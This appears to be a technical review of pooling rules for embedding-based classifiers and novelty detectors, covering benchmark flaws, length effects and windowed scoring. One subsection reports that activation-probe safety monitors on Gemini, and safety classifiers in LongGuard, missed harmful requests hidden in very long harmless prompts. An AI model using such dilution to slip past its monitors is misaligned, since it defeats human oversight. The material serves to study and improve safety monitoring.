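The best rule beats the last token by 1.6 points. Before the experiment, Agarwal had set 5 points as the smallest difference worth detecting for a single concept, and estimated that average differences above about 1.5 points would be reliable, a threshold this lead just passes. The significance test compares ranks, and two rules must be 8.07 places apart to differ significantly. The hierarchical mean and the last token are 8.42 places apart, but the plain mean and the last token are only 6.15 apart, so the benchmark doesn't establish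 a difference between averaging all tokens and using the last one.

The method used to derive the classifier's direction from the labelled vectors matters far more than the pooling rule. Averaged over all concepts and pooling rules, the simplest method, which subtracts one group's mean vector from the other's, reached 73.7%, while RepE, a method from research on controlling language models, reached 59.1%. This 14.6-point gap is about nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token.

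### Worse than guessing

Agarwal reports results near chance under every pooling rule for five of the seven concepts with paired passages. The averages are 38.9% for causation, 40.5% for hedging, 40.8% for contrast and 41.2% for legal language, and the fifth concept is negation. A reference method that weights tokens by their influence on the model's output was also near chance. Agarwal concludes that the models' vectors at the chosen layer don't represent these concepts in a usable form, so no pooling rule could help.

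But an AUROC of 39% is below the 50% expected by chance, so the classifiers tend to rank the two versions in the wrong order. The way the experiment divided the passages may be the cause.

Agarwal used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the passages into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Suppose a news report about a strike contains "because", and its paired version doesn't. If the version without "because" is in the training data, the classifier is trained on the strike, the company and the place names with the label "no causation". When it is tested on the other version, nearly all the text favors that label, which is now wrong. If passages are assigned at random, the paired version will be in the training data about four times out of five. Agarwal describes no step that keeps the two versions in the same part.

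If this is what happened, the low results are weak evidence about what the vectors contain. The same split would also lower the reference method's results. This explanation would fit another of Agarwal's observations, that a more flexible classifier did even worse on these concepts, since a flexible classifier can memorise individual passages more easily. The explanation is untested, but repeating the analysis with paired versions kept together would be a simple check.

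Scores below chance also distort the ranking of the rules. The first token of the input is a fixed start marker. In a causal decoder its vector is the same for every text, so it contains no information about the passage and its AUROC is about 50%. On Llama, it still ranks first among the 19 rules for causation and for hedging. Over the whole benchmark, its average rank of 13.00 is slightly better than the last token's 13.12, although its AUROC is 26 points lower. Agarwal's significance test covers 11 concepts, including causation, hedging and contrast.

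The following AUROCs, in per cent, are for Llama. The first two concepts compare different texts and the other four compare paired versions.

| Concept | Last token | Mean of last 16 | Mean of all | Element-wise max | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 48.9 |
| Positive film reviews | 93.4 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| Frustration | 87.0 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 50.0 |
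| Conditionality | 69.3 | 59.2 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| Causation | 41.8 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 49.9 |
| Hedging | 39.1 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

Frustration is the most informative of the paired concepts here, because the classifiers clearly succeed on it. Its passages come from business reviews, Reddit posts and news, and the rewriting softens or removes the words that express annoyance. The mean does as well as the last token, and element-wise max pooling does six to seven points worse. So averaging 300 to 500 token vectors can preserve a difference in wording that a classifier has learned to recognise. The preprint doesn't report how many words were changed in each passage, so it isn't clear how small that difference is.

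For conditionality, the AUROC falls as more tokens are averaged, from 74.8% for the last four tokens to 69.3% for the last eight, 59.2% for the last 16 and 41.6% for all tokens. Dilution alone would not explain this, because it would bring the AUROC down towards 50%, not below it. There is also no obvious reason for words such as "if" to be concentrated at the end of a passage. The rewriting may have left traces in the last tokens, while the full average may suffer from the same problem as it does for causation and hedging.

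### Definitions that don't fit the results

Agarwal also makes the stronger claim that the leading rule, the hierarchical mean, beats the last token by 4.2 to 11.3 points on concepts of medium difficulty in every model. The published results for Llama don't match this. Among the concepts Agarwal counts as medium, the hierarchical mean leads by 0.7 points on frustration but trails by 3.7 on film reviews and by 20 on conditionality.

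It is also unclear why the hierarchical mean beats the plain mean. By definition, it divides a text into four equal sections, averages each, and averages the four results. When the length is a multiple of four, this equals the plain mean. Otherwise the last section is up to three tokens shorter, and in a text of 300 to 500 tokens no token's weight changes by more than about 3%. Yet on Llama the hierarchical mean scores 2.0 points higher than the plain mean on film reviews and 7.6 points higher on conditionality. Such small changes in weight seem unlikely to explain these gains, so the program may not follow the definition.

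Another rule supposedly uses one random token from each passage, but its results are within half a point of mean pooling for all six concepts in the table. In a causal decoder, a token near the start of a passage reflects only a few words, so a single random token should do noticeably worse. The rule may actually average a random selection of tokens, which would produce results like these.

Agarwal acknowledges one faulty rule, meant to select words by their grammatical relations. A problem with the parser made it identical to the plain mean in every passage. Two other rules share a formula for the first token but score 50.2% and 66.3%, so at least one of the definitions must be wrong. The last token and the plain mean are simple enough that their results are probably sound. The hierarchical mean ranked first, but that result needs to be replicated from the released vectors before anyone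 adopts the rule.

### Single sentences

Element-wise max pooling did badly on the documents in the CVDD experiments and on PoolBench's long passages, but it does better on single sentences. Hazenoot and colleagues classified sentences from company reports and news by whether they concern environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each subject. They tested last-token, mean and max pooling on four decoders.

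The most accurate environmental classifier used the last token (95.1%). Among classifiers on a decoder's internal vectors, max pooling was best for the social (92.2%) and governance (86.4%) sentences, but its margins were small. The governance result comes from Llama, and the pooling rule that performed best for Llama on a separate validation set reached 86.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.6 points.

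Text length may explain the difference from PoolBench. In a sentence of 25 tokens, one relevant token makes up 4% of the text, and only 24 others could supply the maximum in each dimension. In a passage of 400 tokens, 399 others could, so the highest values are more likely to come from ordinary words. The studies also differ in their models, subjects and classifiers, so this comparison can't establish whether length is the cause.

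The sentences also test vocabulary as much as subtler features. On governance, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 85.6%, less than a percentage point below the best decoder result. Even a short sentence is likely to contain more than one word typical of its subject, so the signal may not be confined to one token.

Hazenoot and colleagues wrapped each sentence in a fixed statement that directs the model towards the subject they wanted to measure. This especially helps the last token, since its vector can reflect both the statement and the sentence. They chose the wording by hand from two to nine candidates per model and subject, comparing them on the same 2,000 sentences, which makes the results slightly optimistic. A novelty detector can't use such a statement in the same way, because nobody knows in advance what the anomaly will be about.

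One of their additional experiments does plant a signal in other text, using artificial paragraphs of $n$ sentences, $k$ of them about the chosen subject. They checked whether the score rose with $k$. With mean pooling, the linear classifier's score tracked $k$ more closely than that of a competing method for finding concepts in a model's vectors.

Tracking $k$, the number of relevant sentences, is a different task from detecting the first one. If a relevant sentence scores 1 and any other scores 0, the average over ten sentences rises by 0.1 for each relevant one, so it measures quantity well. The maximum rises to 1 at the first relevant sentence and stays there, so it would be useless for counting but better at detecting the first. The experiment also relied on a classifier specific to the subject, and the planted text was a whole sentence about that subject.

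### The last token as a summary

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the last token separated true from false answers to questions, and positive from negative business reviews, better than max pooling over the tokens did. This held in all three models they used, which were instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They read the vectors at a layer a little before the middle.

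A true and a false answer to the same question can differ by only a few words, so the answers have some relevance to localized errors. The last token's vector can reflect how the question and answer fit together, because by then the model has processed the question and all of the answer. Max pooling also uses vectors from earlier positions, where the answer was still incomplete.

That advantage depends on how close the error is to the end of the text. A one- or two-sentence answer ends soon after the error, but in a 600-token medical answer with the wrong dose in the second paragraph, the last token comes hundreds of tokens later, after closing advice that may be unrelated to the dose. Neither task in this study tests whether the last token's vector still reflects an error that far back.

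### From a labelled difference to a novelty score

All of these supervised results depend on labels. Sadeghi and Becker's method shows what the labels contribute. Its starting point is the difference between the mean vectors of the two groups, $\Delta\mu$. To get a direction that separates the groups well, the method corrects this difference for the variation within each group, $\Sigma$. Without the adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when examples are scarce, the direction is

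$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The Mahalanobis distance also uses $\Sigma^{-1}$, which can be computed from reference texts alone. It doesn't use $\Delta\mu$, because computing that requires examples of the anomaly.

The earlier calculation with BERT's 768 dimensions showed how much an unknown direction lowers the detection rate at a fixed threshold. The same reasoning gives an AUROC, which is what most supervised studies report. Suppose both groups have normally distributed vectors with the same known covariance, and their means are $D$ standard deviations apart along the best direction. With $d$ dimensions and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

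$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{classifier}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{Mahalanobis}}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{d+D^2}}\right)$$

For vectors with 4,096 numbers, the two formulas give:

| Separation $D$ | Classifier | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 52.8% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 78.0% |

The best environmental classifier of Hazenoot and colleagues had an AUROC of 98.5%, which corresponds to a separation of about 3.1. If that separation lay in a single vector of 4,096 numbers, a Mahalanobis detector would reach about 53%. The pooled vector would be the same in both cases, and so would the information in it. (Their actual classifier combined many layers, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.)

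Real results on the IMDB film reviews show a gap of this kind. Agarwal's classifier separated positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of 93.4% using Llama's last token and 87.8% using the mean. Xiao and Fan's novelty detectors, fitted only to positive reviews, scored between 43.7% and 56.5% on the same collection. The models are not identical and the texts may differ in length, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a pooled embedding can retain a reviewer's verdict even when the verdict has almost no effect on the novelty score.

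In the supervised results for Llama, last-token pooling scores 5.6 points higher than mean pooling on film reviews. A novelty detector that isn't given the direction of the signal may lose that entire advantage. A pooling rule that preserves less of the signal but also reduces ordinary variation could perform better.

Training a classifier on labels also prevents the kind of reversed ranking that mean pooling often produced on the Web of Science abstracts. Removing hedges from a passage could move its vector closer to the centre of the reference texts. A distance-based detector would then rate the altered passage as more ordinary than the original, but a classifier could learn to recognise the change perfectly.

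Marker words such as "because", "but" and "not" are poor examples of novelty. They are common in ordinary texts, as "500 mg" is in medical writing, so a detector should not score them as unusual.

A novelty detector can succeed where a linear classifier fails. Suppose ordinary texts lie near 0 in some direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and half the anomalies lie near −5 and half near 5. The ordinary texts and the anomalies have the same mean, so a linear classifier does no better than guessing, but distance from the centre separates them almost perfectly. Even if the PoolBench results for causation and hedging were exactly at chance, they would rule out only a difference that a straight boundary can capture.

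None of the studies described here plants a short anomaly in a normal text and then compares novelty scores under several pooling rules. PoolBench's paired passages show how such a test could work. A detector would be trained only on ordinary passages and then score both versions of each held-out passage. The result would be the share of pairs in which the altered version scores higher, with 50% as chance. Because both versions have the same subject and author, those sources of variation would largely cancel out. The rewriting would have to introduce something unusual, such as a wrong number or a misplaced name, instead of removing a common connective. The altered passages' scores would also have to be compared with those of unrelated ordinary texts, because a detector in use doesn't have the correct version of the passage it is judging.

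## What happens as the text gets longer

Averaging dilutes an anomaly of fixed size as more ordinary text surrounds it. In a language model, the vectors of ordinary tokens also change with the length of the text, which the dilution formula does not account for. This change can hide an anomaly, and it can give an ordinary text a high novelty score if the detector was fitted on shorter texts.

### Length collapse

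Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (PLM stands for pretrained language model), report that the embeddings of longer texts crowd together, which they call length collapse. They attribute this to attention, which computes a weighted average over the text for each token. Like a low-pass filter, this averaging smooths out the differences between tokens and keeps what they share. They prove that the filtering gets stronger in longer sequences, so after many layers little remains except the shared part. Their remedy is to adjust how sharply the softmax concentrates the attention weights, which needs no retraining.

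*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) describes how, if the tokens are independent, the variance of an attention output across texts tends to zero as the texts get longer, as it does for a plain average.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same comments to different lengths, which kept the authors and topics constant. With the embedding model BGE, the average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the cut-off increased. With DeBERTa, an encoder not trained to produce embeddings, the average similarity between random pairs was 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120.

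Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that length is not the main reason embeddings get closer together as texts get longer. They built longer texts from the same sentences by repeating a sentence, joining it to the sentences that follow it, or joining it to random ones. On scientific abstracts, going from one sentence to ten reduced the average distance between embeddings about three times as much with random sentences as with repetition. This suggests that mixed content reduces the distance more than token count does.

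They also derive how far an average lies from its parts. If $k$ sentence vectors have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine distance of $C$, their average cosine distance from the pooled vector is

$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

For ten sentences with $C=0.4$, the distance is 0.2, and with $C=0.1$ it is about 0.05. Real encoders don't simply average sentence vectors, but in 600 groups of ten sentences the two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.88.

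Another of their theorems is that pooling always shrinks the distances within a collection. For distances based on dot products, their formula limits the loss to $1/n$ of the original distance in a collection of $n$ vectors, or 0.1% for 1,000 vectors. But cosine distance shrinks substantially, because averaging makes the vectors shorter. If random sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.4, averages of ten sentences have a similarity of about 0.87.

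### When crowding matters for a detector

Crowding doesn't necessarily harm detection. Gao and colleagues note that BGE, E5 and MPNet embeddings of the same sentences have average distances of about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, yet the three models perform comparably in practice. Crowding affects the Mahalanobis distance even less, since its scores don't change if every text is equally long and all deviations shrink by the same factor.

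Mixed lengths are more of a problem. Suppose a detector for 768-dimensional vectors learns only from single sentences, whose average squared distance is 768. A text whose vector is the average of ten unrelated ordinary sentences would score about 77. An anomalous ten-sentence text could then score far above others of its length and still score below a typical single sentence. Sentences in a real text share a topic, so the actual drop should be smaller.

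Subtracting the average embedding doesn't remove the effect of text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, the similarity between centred DeBERTa embeddings was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each sat in their own region away from the centre. A detector fitted on medium-length texts could therefore flag a long text just for its length.

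*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reaches a different conclusion, but it does not give good evidence that embeddings ignore length. Over 4,410 examples, it found no embedding dimension that correlated strongly with a text's length relative to its original, and the correlations centred on zero. But their standard deviation was about 0.2, whereas chance would give about 0.015 if the examples were independent. Many weakly correlated dimensions can also predict length when combined.

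### Inserting a passage at the start or the end

Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, come closest to measuring how much a short insertion moves an embedding. They took 200 texts from each of five collections, including medical abstracts, essays and product reviews, inserted meaningless placeholder text (Lorem Ipsum) into each, and compared the new embedding with the original. The table gives the average cosine similarity after an insertion equal to 20% of the text, grouped by how the model represents word order.

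| How the model represents position | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| A rotation that depends on position | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| An attention adjustment that depends on distance (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

If a model averaged all tokens equally, and the inserted text's vector were at right angles to the document's and the same length, a 20% insertion would give a similarity of 0.981. For a similarity of 0.885, the insertion would need 53% of the document's weight, and for 0.819 it would need 70%. By this rough estimate, text at the start has far more influence than its share of the tokens.

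The end figures probably understate the influence of late text. Lee and colleagues cut texts that exceeded a model's limit from the end, and three of their models accept only 512 tokens. Some of their essays run to tens of thousands of words. In such a text, an insertion at the end would never reach the model, while one at the start would also push other words past the limit. (The 20% size is also missing from the list of sizes in their experimental design.)

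Truncation can't fully explain this. Lee and colleagues also estimated each sentence's weight in the document vector. They shuffled the sentences first, so that writers' habit of putting important points early couldn't affect the result. The weights fell with position most clearly in texts of 5 to 15 sentences, many of which would fit within the limits. In these texts, the correlation between position and weight was about −0.20 for the models in the first two rows of the table and −0.12 for ALiBi. In texts of 55 to 65 sentences, it was close to zero.

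Deleting half the text from the middle still left a median similarity of 95% to the original. If removing that much text changes the vector so little, a wrong dose seems unlikely to change it much.

Three odd tokens in a 600-token answer make up 0.5% of the text, while the smallest insertion in these experiments was 5%. In the equal-weight calculation, a 0.5% insertion gives a similarity of 0.99999. Lorem Ipsum is also much stranger than "500 mg" in a medical answer. Lee and colleagues did not compare how far the embeddings moved with the ordinary variation between texts, so even a large movement doesn't show that a novelty detector would flag the insertion.

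### First-token, last-token and averaged embeddings

Lee and colleagues don't separate their results by pooling rule, but other studies do. With first-token (CLS) pooling, early text has more influence. *LMK > CLS* (2026) found that the CLS token concentrates its attention on early tokens, and that training on short texts strengthens this tendency. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) studied mGTE, which pools the first token, and divided its long inputs into 128-token blocks. The first block received the most attention, but attention explained only part of the opening segment's excessive influence on the embedding.

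Last-token (EOS) pooling can instead give the end of a text the most influence on the embedding. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) removed one segment at a time from 600 documents and measured the change in a last-token embedding from Qwen3-0.6B. Removing the final segment changed the embedding by 0.102, while removing an earlier one changed it by 0.010 to 0.014. After fine-tuning on data without a positional skew, the changes were more even, ranging from 0.059 to 0.088.

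The pooling rule alone doesn't determine position bias. In *PosIR* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B favoured the beginning of a document even though it pools the last token, though its sensitivity also spiked at the final position. NV-Embed-v2, which averages after a learned attention layer, favoured the end. In *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the full text a similarity of 0.87 to its beginning, 0.75 to its middle and 0.73 to its end.

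The last token has another limitation in long texts. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that the longer a sequence is, the harder it is for a causal model to distinguish it from the same sequence with its final token repeated once more. With repeated digits in Gemma 7B, the difference between the two vectors was close to the limit of numerical precision at a length of about 50. Varied digits delayed the effect, and ordinary prose is more varied still, so repeated digits are a worst case. But if the vector loses a difference, a last-token detector can't recover it.

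### From short training texts to very long ones

The largest effect of length was found in classifiers trained on labelled data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the token vectors of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training requests were short, with the attacks under 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they embedded harmful requests in large amounts of program code. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful passage is therefore confined to a small part of the text, although it is a whole request rather than a wrong number.

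| Pooling in the classifier | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Highest token in each head | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
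| Highest token in each of 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |

Mean pooling worked tolerably on short prompts but missed nearly every attack in the long ones. Attention pooling did little better, possibly because softmax divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. If attention gives a suspicious token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, that token receives 23% of the total weight in a 500-token text but only 0.016% in a 900,000-token text. The same could happen to the heads of AP-OOD if their sharpness is chosen on short texts. *LongGuard* (2026) similarly found that safety classifiers' attention to a harmful passage fell as harmless text grew around it, but not when the passage was repeated throughout.

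The window rule computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It caught 97% of the long attacks without training on long texts. Training an attention classifier on long texts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Rules that used the highest single-token score caught almost every attack, but one of them flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

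Kramár and colleagues chose all thresholds on short texts and report error rates at those thresholds, not AUROCs. The mean's 99% miss rate could therefore come partly from a threshold that is too high for long texts. Adjusting the threshold for length might catch some of the missed attacks, but a request of a few hundred tokens would still be a tiny share of a long prompt.

Windows help less when the test texts are closer in length to the training texts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which introduced the window rule used here, compared several rules on Llama-3.3-70B. Attention, a softmax-weighted score, and the plain mean did best overall, while the last token consistently did badly. Windows nearly matched the best rules on one dataset.

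*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) breaks down results by the length of the generated output for a detector trained on labelled false answers. The detector's AUROC was between 95.5% and 98.0% in four groups of shorter outputs, but 86.5% for the longest tenth, which had at least 292 characters. That group had only 31 examples and an uncertainty of 8 points, so the drop may be due to chance. There seems to be no similar breakdown for an unsupervised novelty score.

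### Scoring a text in windows

A novelty detector can also divide a text into windows, score each one and keep the highest score. The next table illustrates this with calculated, not measured, results for a 5,000-token text in which 20 adjacent tokens each score 2σ too high. The calculation assumes that all token scores are independent and normally distributed, and that window boundaries split the 20-token passage no more than necessary. The false-alarm rate is fixed at 5% per text.

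| What the detector averages | Number of scores | Threshold in standard errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens (maximum token score) | 5,000 | 4.26 | 25% |
| Windows of 10 tokens | 500 | 3.71 | nearly 100% |
| Windows of 50 tokens | 100 | 3.28 | 99% |
| Windows of 200 tokens | 25 | 2.87 | 51% |
| Windows of 500 tokens | 10 | 2.57 | 25% |
| The whole text | 1 | 1.64 | 14% |

In a 50-token window, the odd passage raises the average by 40/√50, or 5.66 standard errors, well above the threshold of 3.28. Over the whole text, it raises the average by only 0.57 standard errors. Taking the maximum token score avoids this dilution but uses only one of the 20 odd tokens. A window a little longer than the anomaly combines the evidence from all 20 without adding much ordinary text.

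Window boundaries can reduce this advantage. If one falls in the middle of the passage, each half raises its own window by only 2.83 standard errors, and the detection rate drops from 99% to about 57%. With the passage at a random position, the average rate is about 92%. Starting a new 50-token window every 25 tokens avoids this problem, because at least one of the resulting 199 overlapping windows always contains the whole passage. The threshold rises to no more than 3.47, and the detector still catches at least 98% of the anomalies.

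Windows work less well for very weak, diffuse shifts. If every token scores 0.2σ too high, the 50-token windows catch 96% of the anomalous texts, and the full mean catches practically 100%. At 0.1σ, the windows catch only 39%, while the mean still catches practically all. A detector could use both scores, with a slightly higher threshold for each to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%.

A shared topic also lowers the detection rate for 50-token windows. If any two tokens in a text have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, all windows in an unusual text tend to score high together, and the rate falls to about 60%. Subtracting the text's average score from each window's score removes the shared part and brings the rate back to about 99%. It also removes most of the evidence of a diffuse shift, so this variant suits only localized anomalies.

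Windows also do not solve the problem of an unknown direction. If the 20 token vectors, rather than their scores, shift by two standard deviations in one of 768 directions, a detector that averages the vectors in each window and then computes a Mahalanobis distance detects only about 6% of the anomalies.

The results also depend on whether the detector divides the text before or after the model processes it. If the model processes each window separately, the window with "500 mg" may not include the name of the drug, and then nothing in the window shows that the dose is wrong. Processing the whole text first and then pooling the token vectors in windows keeps that context, but it lets attention spread the anomaly's effect beyond its window and requires a model that accepts the full text.

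### A threshold for each length

The more windows a text has, the higher the threshold must be. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of ordinary 500-token texts, which have ten 50-token windows. If the windows are independent, the same threshold flags 40% of ordinary 5,000-token texts.

When a detector averages a score over tokens, a threshold set on long texts can produce too many or too few false alarms on shorter ones. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studied this in detectors of AI-generated text. Shorter texts have noisier averages, so if only the noise changed, a threshold with 5% false alarms on long human texts would flag about 36% of human texts one-twentieth as long. In the paper's experiment, such a threshold flagged only 1.0% of the shorter human texts because their average score was also lower, but the detector also caught less machine-written text. A correction based only on $\sqrt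 n$ would have moved the threshold in the wrong direction.

It is safer to set the threshold from ordinary texts of similar length. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) similarly compares generated and human text separately at ten sizes between 50 and 500 tokens. Fixed-size windows make the individual scores comparable, but the threshold for a text's highest score must still depend on the number of windows. Long texts are often the rarest in a reference collection, so their threshold is the least certain. For example, with 40 ordinary texts in the longest group, a 5% false-alarm threshold depends on the two highest scores.
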